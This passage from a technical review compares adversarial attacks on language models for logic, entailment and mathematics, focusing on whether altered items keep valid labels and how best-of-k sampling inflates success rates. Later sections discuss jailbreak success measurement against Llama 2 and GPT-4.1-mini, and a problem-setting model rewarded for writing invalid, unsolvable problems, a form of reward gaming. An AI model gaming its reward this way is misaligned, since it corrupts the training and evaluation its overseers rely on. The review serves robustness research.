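In an 18-sentence puzzle, altering one sentence gives an overlap score of 94.4%, and altering two gives 88.9%. So HotFlip and TextFooler typically changed only a sentence or two, while LAVA altered or removed about a third of the text. Word substitution better meets the usual standard that an adversarial edit should be small, but Gaskell and colleagues argue that an attacker confined to tiny edits can find only a narrow range of weaknesses.

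TextFooler's altered text is more fluent on average than one would expect from its worst examples. Human judges rated the grammar of its altered film reviews at 4.01 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for the originals. On SNLI, the altered text scored 4.27 and the originals 4.50.

### Transfer between victims

An attack transfers if it also fools a model that the attacker did not use when creating it. Gaskell and colleagues took the successful attacks on one victim model and measured the share that also fooled another.

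| Attacker | Created against | Tested on | Share that transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAVA | RoBERTa-large | RoBERTa-base | 84.4% |
| LAVA | RoBERTa-large | Distil-RoBERTa | 82.1% |
| LAVA | RoBERTa-base | Distil-RoBERTa | 81.8% |
| LAVA | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | 80.2% |
| TextFooler | RoBERTa-large | RoBERTa-base | 64.6% |
| HotFlip (black-box variant) | RoBERTa-large | RoBERTa-base | 55.1% |

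Multiplying these shares by the adjusted success rates gives the proportion of all puzzles on which each attack fooled both RoBERTa-large and RoBERTa-base: about 24% for LAVA, 12% for HotFlip and 7% for TextFooler. LAVA's advantage over HotFlip is therefore larger when an attack must fool both models.

Gaskell and colleagues conclude that LAVA finds weaknesses common to several models, but larger edits may transfer better because they make a puzzle less like the training data. All three victim models learned from the same puzzles and belong to the same model family, so unfamiliar sentences could mislead them in similar ways even if their reasoning has no shared flaw. The random selector would be a natural control because it changes about as much text as LAVA, but Gaskell and colleagues do not report how often its successful attacks transferred. If that rate were also about 84%, edit size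 would be the likelier explanation.

The search methods may also contribute to the gap. TextFooler stops at the first swap that changes one victim's answer, so the swap may be barely enough to work on that victim and may not affect a slightly different model. LAVA chooses its edits without testing them on the victim, so it has less opportunity to exploit the quirks of one model on one puzzle.

Transfer is even harder to interpret when testers keep the old labels. Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler's successful attacks on other models and found error rates of 32% to 51% on SNLI, compared with 10% to 25% on long film reviews. If a substitution changes the correct answer, every model that gives the new answer is marked wrong, so these spurious successes may transfer especially well between good models. They are also more likely with entailment than with sentiment.

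### Natural logic without a solver

In *NatLogAttack*, Zheng and Zhu (2023) tried to control the label of ordinary English sentences, for which no logic program exists. They used natural logic, a system of inference that works directly on the words of a sentence. For example, "A snow goose is a water bird" implies "A snow goose is a chordate", because "chordate" is a broader term than "water bird". Negation reverses the direction, so a term can be replaced with a narrower one, and "The alien did not throw balls" implies "The alien did not throw tennis balls".

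NatLogAttack starts with a premise and a hypothesis that the victim model has classified correctly, and edits only the hypothesis. A parser determines whether each position allows a broader or a narrower term. The program then replaces a word with a suitable one from WordNet, a database of word relations, or adds or deletes a descriptive phrase. A small language model scores the results for fluency, and the program tries up to 100 of the most fluent ones on the victim. If none succeeds, it starts another round from the most promising attempt, up to 500 attempts in all.

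The rules can keep a label or change it on purpose, but they do not guarantee that the intended label is correct. Zheng and Zhu acknowledge this for adjectives. Deleting an adjective usually gives a broader term, as when "red car" becomes "car", but a fake gun is not a gun. A word can also have several senses, and WordNet may supply a synonym for the wrong one. The fluency filter removes many awkward sentences but does not check whether the conclusion follows.

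Word substitution can also produce examples whose intended label is debatable. In one published attack, the premise is "Many aliens drank some coke", and the program changes "soda" to "alcohol" in the hypothesis "Many aliens drank some soda". The intended label is "contradiction" because coke is not alcohol, but on a strict reading the answer is "neutral", since the aliens could have drunk both. The victim model predicted "entailment", which is wrong either way.

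Zheng and Zhu therefore asked at least three crowd workers to label each successful attack. Their main measure, the human-validated attack success rate, counts an attack only if the victim model mislabels it and most of the workers agree with the intended label. The table gives this rate against BERT, with the average number of queries to the victim model per successful attack in brackets. The Clare attack uses a language model to propose new wording. MED, MNLI and SICK are other collections of sentence pairs.

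| Attacker | SNLI | MED | MNLI | SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NatLogAttack | 35.7% (42.8) | 56.9% (42.7) | 39.7% (50.1) | 43.6% (40.3) |
| TextFooler | 34.5% (58.4) | 47.3% (51.2) | 37.3% (74.7) | 30.7% (50.0) |
| Clare | 19.9% (328.3) | 36.7% (199.7) | 25.2% (299.8) | 23.1% (246.9) |

These attacks were all meant to keep the original label. NatLogAttack had the highest success rate on every dataset, but it beat TextFooler by only 1.2 percentage points on SNLI and 2.4 on MNLI. Its lead was much larger on SICK and on MED, which tests the kind of inference that NatLogAttack's rules describe. It also needed fewer queries than TextFooler and far fewer than Clare.

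Attacks designed to change the correct label needed even fewer queries. When NatLogAttack turned entailments into neutral pairs, it had a validated success rate of 50.7% to 57.4% against RoBERTa and used 2.6 to 4.8 queries on average. These attacks need little searching because they succeed as soon as the victim model repeats its original prediction.

Human validation is stricter than LAVA's relabeling in one respect. If the workers reject the intended label, the attack counts as a failure, even when the victim's answer is also wrong under the correct label. A solver would supply the correct label, so the error would count.

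The result also depends on how people check the altered pairs. In Jin and colleagues' own study, people gave 85% of TextFooler's altered SNLI pairs the same label as the originals. TextFooler succeeded on about 95% of the pairs that BERT first got right. Together, these figures suggest a valid success rate of roughly 81%, more than twice the 34.5% that Zheng and Zhu measured. The studies used different software, judges and samples, and it is unclear which difference matters most.

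Some sentence pairs have no single label that people agree on. *MERGE* (2025) examined pairs from SNLI and MNLI that every tested model got wrong, and found that annotators had disagreed substantially about 66% of them. In one pair, the premise was that two people sign copies of books, and the hypothesis was that they sign copies of "their latest novel". Three of five annotators chose "entailment", although the premise doesn't mention a novel or who wrote the books.

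### Changed labels in recent attacks

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that newer search methods still often change a text's meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates above 99% against some classifiers. Its program can delete words or replace them with ones that a language model predicts from context. Human judges found that 7% of a sample of the altered texts kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense.

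The sample came from a fact-checking task, and 96% of it targeted a version of RoBERTa trained to resist attacks. For that task and model, an automatic measure had given the altered texts an average similarity of 0.84 out of 1. Fazla and colleagues suggest that the language model contributed to the changes in meaning, because a word can fit a sentence perfectly and still mean the opposite of the one it replaces. A change in meaning does not always change the correct label, so the share of valid labels may differ from 7%, but the similarity score did not detect most of the changes in meaning.

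Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, checked directly whether attacks preserve labels by asking ten volunteers to judge whether film reviews altered by five different attacks were positive or negative. The attacks see only the victim model's answer, not its confidence. On short reviews, averaging 20 words, the volunteers' answers matched the original label 62.8% to 70.4% of the time, depending on the attack; guessing would give about 50%. On reviews averaging 215 words, they matched 64.4% to 90.6% of the time.

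The original reviews were fairly clear. In a test that allowed the attacks fewer queries, GPT-4o labeled 91.5% of the short reviews correctly before the attacks and 60.6% to 66.2% afterwards. A short review may contain only one or two words that express an opinion, so replacing them can remove the evidence for its label.

The usual filters for meaning and fluency remove few invalid attacks. *AtomEval* (2026) studies attacks that reword a false claim so that a fact-checking model no longer rejects it. Such an attack is valid only if the new wording makes the same false claim. One kind of attack, written by GPT-4.1, had a success rate of 41.07%. Requiring the new text to be similar to the old lowered the rate to 40.27%, while requiring it to make the same claim lowered it to 2.13%. Another kind had a success rate of 90.03%, which fell to 89.43% with a fluency filter and to 15.11% with the same-claim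 check. That check is automatic, so the exact figures depend on how well it recognises a changed claim.

Whether changing a fact also changes the correct label depends on the task. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes attacks on a news classifier in which "Congress" was replaced with "Senate" and "Wednesday" with "Thursday". The story's topic stays the same, so the label is still correct. If the task were to decide what follows from the story, either swap could change the correct answer.

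Many evaluations still do not check whether an attack changes the correct answer. *PivotAttack* (2026) evaluates attacks by success rate, the share of words changed and an automatic similarity score, and an attack can do well on all three even if it does.

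## Comparison with rewriting by language models

A language model can write attacks that templates and synonym lists cannot. It can put a puzzle into ordinary English, change its subject from people described as round or green to a hospital rota, add rules that nobody defined in advance and make the problem harder. LAVA's templates also make the task easier for the victim model, because every sentence has an obvious formal equivalent. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *HyperLogic* that finding a faithful formal version of a text is itself part of reasoning, and that tests generated from logic largely remove this step. Older tests have also become easy. The researchers gave three leading models of mid-2026 a set of 200 questions from each of seven logic benchmarks, and all three models scored at least 97% on three of the benchmarks.

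The drawback is that the tester loses control over the label. When LAVA deletes a sentence, it also deletes the matching line of logic, but a freely rewritten text has no matching logic to update. Researchers deal with this in four main ways:

- They keep the original label.
- They ask another model whether the meaning has changed.
- They have a model propose a problem together with its answer, and a symbolic program accepts or rejects the pair.
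- They have a model write only the problem, then translate it into logic and let solvers compute the label.

### Rewriting with the original label

*Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes LLM-Attack, an early system that used a language model only to suggest synonyms. It attacks versions of BERT that classify reviews as positive or negative. Like TextFooler, it first ranks the words by their influence on the classifier. For the most influential ones, it prompts ChatGLM-Pro for 15 synonyms that would keep the sentence's meaning and grammar. It does not replace names or pronouns, and its filters reject words that differ too much from the original.

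Wang and colleagues compared LLM-Attack with TextFooler and BAE, which replaces words with ones that BERT predicts for the gap. They applied the same filters to all three. Two people then labeled a sample of the successful attacks and judged whether a computer had altered the text.

| Attack | ASR, short film reviews | ASR, long film reviews | ASR, Yelp reviews | Human labels matching the original | Judged computer-altered |
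|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Attack | 25.5% | 53.7% | 42.3% | 89.1% | 13.0% |
| TextFooler | 31.4% | 76.0% | 66.2% | 78.3% | 56.5% |
| BAE | 16.2% | 36.4% | 21.4% | 77.2% | 39.1% |

On the unaltered reviews, the human labels matched 90.2% of the time, so LLM-Attack's edits seem to have had almost no effect on whether the labels were right. The sample was probably small, since all the human percentages fit 92 judgements, or two on each of 46 texts. If so, LLM-Attack's result differs from the result for the originals by one judgement. GPT-4 also rated the texts for grammar, clarity and how easily a reader could detect the change, but not for whether the label was right.

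Without the filters, TextFooler's success rates were 89.8%, 98.7% and 94.9%. Much of its apparent strength therefore came from swaps that the filters rejected.

These results apply only to sentiment. In one example, LLM-Attack replaced "rewarded" with "advantaged" in "you'll be rewarded with some fine acting", which is odd English but still praise. In RuleTaker, by contrast, even a perfect synonym can change the label.

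The old label is even less suitable if the rewriter adds a premise. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) uses 164 competition mathematics problems with an added premise that contradicts the rest, so the right response is to report that there is no solution. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a small reasoning model, identified the contradiction in none of 274 attempts and gave the original answer in 44% of them, which a tester using the old labels would mark correct.

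### Another model as the judge

*Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes MASTER, a system for stress-testing models on mathematics that adds a judge. A language model may rewrite a problem in any way that keeps its core meaning, and the victim model answers the new version. The judge then checks whether the two problems have the same meaning and whether the victim's answer differs from the original one. The attack succeeds if both are true. Otherwise, the rewriter receives the judge's feedback and tries again, up to 15 times per problem across five parallel conversations.

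The attack made five small models fail on 47% to 94% of the grade-school problems they had originally solved. Hou and colleagues also tested the attack on harder problems from the 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, with GPT-5 as both rewriter and judge. The strongest model they attacked, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, failed on 23% of the AIME problems it had originally solved.

All these figures depend on the judge. In most of the experiments, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was both the rewriter and the judge. Hou and colleagues chose it partly because its judgements agreed well with people's. Still, a model that misses a change in meaning while rewriting may miss it again while judging. The feedback could also help the rewriter find wording that the judge accepts even if the meaning has changed.

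In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) measured how often judges miss a known change. He took 80 passages of ordinary prose and made one edit to each that altered what it claimed, such as changing "some streams" to "all streams". A model then reworded everything except the edited sentence, which it copied exactly. Four judges compared each original with the passage containing only the edit, with the full rewrite, and with the full rewrite again after receiving a checklist that mentioned negation, frequency and scope. They should have rejected every altered passage.

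| Judge | Approved the edit alone | Approved the edit in a full rewrite | Approved the rewrite, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 45% | 79% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16% | 78% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1% | 35% | 0% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0% | 23% | 0% |

The surrounding changes made the same error much harder to catch, or at least easier to excuse. DeepSeek approved one rewrite despite noting a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift", which could easily change the answer to a logic puzzle.

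The checklist helped a lot, but Kaliutau did not test it on full rewrites that preserved the meaning, so it is unclear how many good rewrites it would reject. The results also depend on the task. Gemma 4 31B, the most lenient judge here, approved very few wrong formulas in the FOLIO audit. It may be much better at comparing one sentence with one formula than at finding one changed word in a reworded passage.

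Even a few missed changes can distort an attack success rate. Suppose a model rewrites 1,000 problems and changes the correct answer to 100 of them. The judge catches 70 of these but approves the other 30, along with all 900 good rewrites. If the victim answers those 30 correctly, it is still marked wrong because the labels are the original answers. If it also gets 5% of the good rewrites wrong, it has 75 recorded failures, of which 30 (40%) are spurious. A stronger victim that gets only 1% of the good rewrites wrong has 9 real failures, and the spurious share rises to 77%. A judge that is accurate enough for weak victims may therefore be inadequate for strong ones.

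Testers can also have models solve each rewritten problem again, as Ishraq and colleagues did with three models. This tests the answer directly, but a model can also miss the original answer through its own mistake, so the method discards some valid rewrites, probably including many of the hardest. *Same Task, Different Statement* (2026) describes checking rewrites with automatic rules, a GPT-4o judge and human spot checks. Two people then labeled 240 of the approved rewrites as acceptable or not. They gave the same label to 95.0% of them, which measures their agreement rather than the share of acceptable rewrites.

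### Why unchecked setters produce invalid problems

A model can also write a new problem with a new answer. The attack then doesn't have to preserve the original answer, but the new one may be wrong. In *Lazy Grounding* (2026), a study of AI search agents, a model rewrote questions so that a different answer would be correct. People checked 40 of the rewritten pairs. They found that the new answer was wrong for the original question in all 40, as intended, but could confirm that it was correct for the new question in only 34.

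Training can make this worse if the model that writes the problems gets a higher reward when another model fails to solve them. If the reward is the share of failed attempts, a valid problem that the answering model solves in three of ten attempts gets 0.7. A problem with missing information or a wrong reference answer usually gets the maximum of 1, because no attempt matches the reference answer. Such a problem is also much easier to write than a valid one that the answering model never solves.

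A common defence is to give no reward when every attempt fails. The usual reward, as given in *CompassPlay* (2026), is one minus the success rate if some attempts succeed and others fail, and zero otherwise. This removes the incentive to write impossible problems, but also any reward for valid problems just beyond the answering model's ability.

Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Questioning Language Models* that if the setter and the answering model both start as the same model, there is no reason to trust the setter's answer over the answering model's. For arithmetic and algebra, they instead treat the most common answer over several attempts as correct. The setter earns 1 if some but not all attempts agree with that answer, and 0 if all agree or all differ.

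Ambiguous problems can pass this test. For example, the query about Ann and her club is true or unknown depending on how one reads "either sings or dances". If five attempts give "unknown" and three give "true", the setter gets full reward, just as it would for a clear but fairly difficult puzzle, because a vote can't distinguish disagreement about what the text means from mistakes in reasoning.

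R-Zero, the earlier system that Lai and colleagues compared with their own, also takes its reference answers from a vote. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of those answers fell from 79% to 63%. A similar system for images got worse over three rounds as its setter grew stronger.

### Checking integrals by differentiation

Lai and colleagues address the incentive directly in VHG (verifier-backed hard problem generation). The setter writes a problem x and a reference answer y\*, and earns

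R = V(x, y\*) × (1 − Acc(x, y\*)).

V is 1 if an independent verifier accepts the pair and 0 otherwise. Acc is the share of the answering model's attempts that are correct. An invalid problem therefore scores zero, however often the answering model fails on it.

Integrals suit this method because they are hard to find but easy to check. In one example, the setter started from the function −1/x and produced the problem

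∫ (sin(ln|x|) − cos(ln|x|)) / x² dx.

One correct answer is −sin(ln|x|)/x. Finding it takes some insight, but anyone who knows the standard rules can check it by differentiating it and recovering the expression under the integral sign. VHG does this check with SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics.

The setter learned to write valid problems first and hard ones later. Over the first 50 training steps, the share of valid problems rose from 30.6% to 65.2%, while the answering model's success rate on them rose slightly, from 36.2% to 42.0%. By step 200, 75.5% of the problems were valid and the success rate on them had fallen to 17.6%. The verifier was still needed after training to filter out the remaining invalid problems.

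Lai and colleagues then trained the answering model on the accepted problems and repeated the process twice. Both the setter and the answering model began as Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. The table shows first-attempt accuracy on a set of competition integrals.

| System | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VHG | 28.8% | 45.4% | 49.7% | 51.0% |
| R-Zero | 28.8% | 31.9% | 30.7% | 30.5% |

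R-Zero's small gain came in the first round, and its accuracy then slipped, as expected if its reference answers were getting worse. However, the verifier may not explain the whole gap. VHG starts from textbook problems, while R-Zero starts without any outside data, and the two systems did not have the same amount of computing. With some extra training examples, standard reinforcement learning without a setter reached 42.9%, only 2.5 percentage points below VHG after one round. Running VHG with the verifier switched off would isolate the verifier's effect.

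A symbolic check can confirm an answer that the answering model never finds, which is its clearest advantage. In the third round, 8.7% of the problems VHG generated were valid but the answering model failed every attempt at them. R-Zero has to discard such problems because it has no vote to take an answer from. These may be the most valuable problems for an attacker, since the victim always fails and the label is still reliable.

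Systems in other fields also use symbolic checks. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) gives no reward for invalid optimisation problems. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), the setter writes a program and an input, and running the program produces the answer. This method is closer to LAVA, which also computes a label instead of checking a proposed one.

None of these checks requires interpreting a story. An integral is already a formula, so differentiating the answer checks exactly the problem given to the victim. If the setter had turned the integral into a word problem about water flowing into a tank, differentiating the answer could not confirm that the word problem described that integral.

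### The same system with a model as verifier

For general mathematics, where no single program can check every answer, Lai and colleagues replaced SymPy with a language model. Simple rules first reject malformed problems and close copies. DeepSeek V3.2 then judges whether the problem is clear, the solution is correct and the final answer covers everything asked. GPT-5.4 checks the problems again before the answering model trains on them.

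Overall accuracy across eight benchmarks rose from 56.8% to 69.0%, compared with 67.6% for standard reinforcement learning and 66.2% for R-Zero's best round. The lead over standard reinforcement learning was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the first round on integrals. The tasks are too different to attribute the smaller lead to the verifier, but the results suggest that a model-based check can still be useful for training. Evaluation requires more certainty about the labels, because each wrong label can count as a failure by the victim model.

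The published examples also show that such a judge may accept an ambiguous rewrite. One seed problem was to factor 2x² − 8 fully, which gives 2(x − 2)(x + 2). The setter changed it to "Fully factor 12x⁴ − 27". The usual school answer is 3(2x² − 3)(2x² + 3), but 2x² − 3 factors further if the coefficients may include square roots. The seed problem has the same answer whether or not square roots are allowed, so the rewrite introduced the ambiguity.

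Another example has a correct label but is not really harder. The seed gives two facts about a triangle with sides a, b and c, equivalent to (b − c)/(b + c) = 1/29 and (c − a)/(c + a) = 1/27, and asks for a quantity equal to (a − b)/(a + b). The two facts fix the proportions a : b : c as 13 : 15 : 14, so the answer is −1/14. The setter's version adds the condition a/13 = b/15, which follows from the other two and gives a shortcut to the same answer. The original Qwen model still failed every sampled attempt at this version, so a low success rate does not prove that the setter made the problem harder.

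### Problems that solvers label after formalisation

HyperLogic covers logic expressed in ordinary prose, which these checks leave out. It is a Chinese-language benchmark, not an attack on a particular model, but the same method could label attacks. Zhang and colleagues began with 228 short problems written by undergraduates who had studied logic. Language-model agents then made the problems harder by adding branches, misleading details and "what if" questions. One agent planned the changes, two wrote the new background and questions, and a fourth reviewed the result without seeing any answers.

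No agent has to solve the problem at this stage, so the problems can be harder than the models that wrote them could solve. Once the text is final, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 independently formalise it by listing the unknown facts, the values each could take and the constraints in the text. Solvers, including Z3, then find which combinations of values satisfy all the constraints. A statement is possible if it holds in at least one of these combinations and necessary if it holds in all of them. If the constraints contradict each other, the system counts every statement as neither possible nor necessary, whereas in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

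A human logic expert then reviews both formalisations with help from an AI agent. To find missing rules, they generate situations that the formal version allows and check whether the text forbids them. To find invented rules, they remove a constraint and check whether the text permits the situations this adds. For example, suppose the formal version of the puzzle about Ann requires each member to do exactly one of the two activities. Removing "not both" would allow Ann to sing and dance, and the reviewer would have to decide whether the text rules that out.

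The review found many problems, even where the two formalisations had produced the same answer.

| Finding | The two answers agreed | The two answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Both formalisations correct | 58.7% | 9.5% (same answer in different notation) |
| One needed correction | – | 81.1% |
| Both needed correction | 27.0% | 5.3% |
| Ambiguous text | 14.3% | 4.2% |

A faulty formalisation can still give the right answer, so 27.0% is not the share of wrong labels. But the figure shows that agreement between two models from different companies is weak evidence that either interpreted the text correctly. The expert corrected the faulty versions and clarified or removed the ambiguous problems.

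The finished benchmark has two parts, Base and Hard. Base has 195 items with an average of 4.7 questions each, and a model gets credit for an item only if it answers every question correctly. Hard has 100 single-question items with far more combinations to consider. The scores below are for models released between June and August 2026, so they do not cover the newest models available at the end of the year.

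| Model | Base | Hard, no tools | Hard, able to run code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.6% | 13.7% | 40.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.2% | 15.6% | 55.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.9% | 4.0% | 41.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.5% | 12.0% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.8% | 9.3% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 45.6% | 3.0% | 20.7% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 44.6% | 5.0% | 26.0% |

Every model scored at least 12 percentage points lower on Base than on the students' original problems, but part of that drop comes from the all-or-nothing scoring. In per-question accuracy, GPT-5.6 Sol did better on Base (92.6%) than on the originals (89.8%), as did Claude Opus 5 (88.9% against 86.5%). The other five models did worse on Base by this measure too.

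The two leading models are also the two that formalised the problems. If a model misread a rule while formalising it and the expert missed the mistake, that model could be marked correct for repeating the misreading as a victim. Their lead may instead reflect greater ability, but using models from outside the test to produce the labels would rule out this bias.

Results on Hard also give a rough idea of how much the labels depend on expert review. In another test, where the models could use the modelling software that had produced the gold labels, Claude Opus 5 answered 57.0% of the items correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 45.7%. The conditions differed from those in labelling, since using the software was optional and each attempt had a three-hour limit. Still, judging by these scores, a single unreviewed formalisation by either model could give the wrong label for around half of the hardest problems.

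### The methods side by side

To get reliable labels, LAVA gives up natural wording, VHG's symbolic version gives up prose altogether, and HyperLogic gives up full automation. Rewriting with a language model and either keeping the old label or relying on a model judge avoids these trade-offs but provides the least reliable labels.

| Method | Label reliability | Naturalness | Range | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
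| LAVA | High if the logic matches the text and has a definite answer | Grammatical but monotonous | Texts with a matching logic program | One to two days on one graphics card |
| Model rewrites, old label stays (LLM-Attack) | Good for sentiment in a small human check; poor for entailment | High; judges suspected 13% of texts | Tasks where synonyms rarely change the answer | One model request per attacked word, plus victim queries |
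| Model rewrites, another model judges (MASTER) | Depends on the judge, which may miss small changes | Free wording | Almost any task with known answers | Up to 45 model calls per problem, including the victim's |
| Model proposes problem and answer, symbolic program checks them (VHG) | Very high for the property checked | Formulas instead of prose | Problems whose answers a program can check | About 2,300 GPU-hours for three rounds on integrals |
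| Model writes the problem, solvers label it after formalisation (HyperLogic) | High after expert review, much lower without it | Free prose | Logic problems with a finite set of possibilities | Several agents and expert time for each item |

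## How best-of-k decoding changes success rates and label reliability

LAVA's success rate of 28.6% comes from a single attack on each puzzle. The attacker draws its edits at random from the probabilities it has learned, so a second run on the same puzzle usually gives a different attack. Best-of-k decoding makes k attempts and keeps the most damaging one. Gaskell and colleagues add it to an attacker they have already trained, so it requires more attempts but no further training:

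1. The attacker draws k sets of edits for one puzzle, and the program applies each set to the text and the logic.
2. The solver computes a gold label for each of the k versions.
3. The victim reads each version and gives a probability for that version's gold label.
4. The program keeps the version with the lowest probability, which is the one with the highest loss.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the victim gives the gold label. Suppose three versions have the gold labels "true", "false" and "true", and the victim gives those labels probabilities of 0.98, 0.31 and 0.74. The losses are 0.02, 1.17 and 0.30, so the program keeps the second version, which the victim wrongly labels "true".

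The victim model outputs whichever answer it assigns a probability above 0.5, so if any of the k versions causes a wrong answer, the version with the highest loss does too. The attack on a puzzle therefore succeeds if at least one of the k attempts succeeds.

With k = 16, the success rate against RoBERTa-large rises from 28.6% to 47% or 49%. Gaskell and colleagues report both of the higher figures for the same setting without explaining the difference, which is too small to affect the argument below.

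### Why 16 attempts fail on half the puzzles

Let p be the probability that one random attack on a particular puzzle succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The success rate over a set of puzzles is therefore

ASR(k) = the average over puzzles of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

When k is 1, the success rate is the average of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds on a given puzzle. For LAVA, this average is 0.286. If every puzzle had that same p, at least one of 16 attempts would succeed on 99.5% of puzzles. The measured rate is about half that, so p must vary widely. Most attempts succeed on some puzzles, while almost none succeed on many others. If every p were either 0 or 1, the rate would stay at 28.6% regardless of the number of attempts.

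Some of the variation arises because LAVA never succeeds on the one-fifth of puzzles whose proofs have length zero. But this explains little of the shortfall. If the other four-fifths all had the same per-attempt success probability p, 16 attempts would still succeed on almost 80% of all puzzles.

A beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, can show what sort of spread would fit. It has two parameters, a and b, and an average of a/(a + b). Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give an exact formula for the success rate when p follows this distribution. For a whole number of attempts, it is equivalent to

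ASR(k) = 1 − [b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)].

The parameters a = 0.114 and b = 0.286 are only illustrative, chosen to match LAVA's two published rates. They give a success rate of about 49% at k = 16. About 44% of puzzles would then have p below 1%, and about 16% would have p above 90%.

A very different distribution matches them equally well, one in which the attacker always fails on 51% of puzzles and has a 58% chance of success per attempt on the other 49%.

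| Attempts (k) | Same p for every puzzle | Beta distribution | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.6% | 28.5% | 28.6% |
| 4 | 74.0% | 39.5% | 47.5% |
| 16 | 99.5% | 48.5% | 49.0% |
| 100 | 100% | 58.3% | 49.0% |

The last two columns are nearly equal at 1 and 16 attempts but not at 4 or 100. Rates at two values of k therefore cannot show whether an attacker would do better with more attempts.

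Language models that try a problem many times also succeed less often than their average solve rate would suggest if all problems were equally hard. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves competition mathematics problems on 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in 10 attempts. The measured solve rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

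The hard cases also determine how fast the success rate rises as k grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that the chance of failing every attempt at a single problem shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over many problems can shrink much more slowly, because problems with a tiny p come to make up most of the remaining failures. In the beta illustration, the share of puzzles that the model fails on all k attempts is roughly proportional to k to the power of −0.114, so halving it would take more than 400 times as many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues also describe an exception, a model whose safeguards failed on every test prompt within the allowed number of attempts. Because there was no group of very resistant prompts, the attack success rate rose much faster for this model than for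 the others.

p depends on the attacker as well as the victim, so a low p does not prove that the victim reasons well about a puzzle. LAVA's training objective is highest when the attacker puts all its probability on one set of edits. An attacker close to that point would make 16 nearly identical attempts, differing mainly in the facts that the program randomly picks as conditions for new rules. All 16 could fail even if a more varied attacker would find edits that fool the victim. Gaskell and colleagues trained LAVA to succeed on a single attempt, and training an attacker to succeed at least once in 16 would encourage more varied edits.

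### Typical attacks and best attacks

The one-attempt rate is an average-case measure that estimates how often a typical attack from this attacker works. As k grows, the rate moves towards a worst-case measure, the share of puzzles for which the attacker can produce any successful attack. LAVA's 47% or 49% supports the claim that, for nearly half of the puzzles, LAVA can find a version that fools RoBERTa-large in 16 attempts. It does not mean that the model gets nearly half of all edited puzzles wrong.

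The best-of-k success rate can change even when the one-attempt rate does not. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model comply with harmful requests. They varied how randomly two Llama 2 chat models sampled words. The one-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, while the rate for the best of 49 attempts rose with randomness. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many prompts, but it raised the chance for some prompts from almost zero to a small value, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 attempts.

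Comparing one attack's best-of-k success rate with another's one-attempt rate can make an ordinary attack look impressive. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an earlier study that reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. The study allowed the first method 392 responses per prompt and the second one. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 responses 98% of the time. Even with equal budgets, the ranking can depend on k. Feng and colleagues compared two jailbreak methods against GPT-4.1-mini and found that the one with the lower success rate on a single attempt had the higher rate by the fifteenth attempt.

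Attacks on reasoning are most naturally compared by the number of victim queries per puzzle. Best-of-16 decoding takes 16 victim queries and 16 solver calls per puzzle. Over the whole RuleTaker test set, that is about 323,000 victim queries, close to the roughly estimated 350,000 for training the attacker. TextFooler needs an estimated 120 to 470 victim queries on a 59-word puzzle. TextFooler and the HotFlip variant both search on the victim, so LAVA's best-of-16 rate is in some ways a fairer match for HotFlip's 21.5% than LAVA's one-attempt rate, although LAVA still has the advantage of larger edits.

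A fair comparison with LAVA gives the random selector the same number of attempts. The random selector fooled RoBERTa-large 10.4% of the time with one attempt. Its rate with 16 attempts could be from 10.4% to 82.7%, depending on how its successes are spread across puzzles. Its edits probably vary more than LAVA's, so it may gain more from extra attempts. LAVA's clear lead at k = 1 therefore doesn't show how much its training contributes at k = 16.

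When Chouldechova and colleagues submitted unaltered harmful prompts to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, using very random sampling, at least one response was judged a success for 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had scored 88% with about the same number of attempts. The two studies did not use identical judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new attack show that it beats repeated sampling.

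### How wrong labels become successes

The calculations so far assume correct gold labels. Now suppose that a label is wrong with probability e, that the victim's answer is wrong with probability q, and that these errors are independent. Suppose also that the only possible answers are "true" and "false". Each attempt then has one of four outcomes.

| | Victim right | Victim wrong |
|---|---|---|
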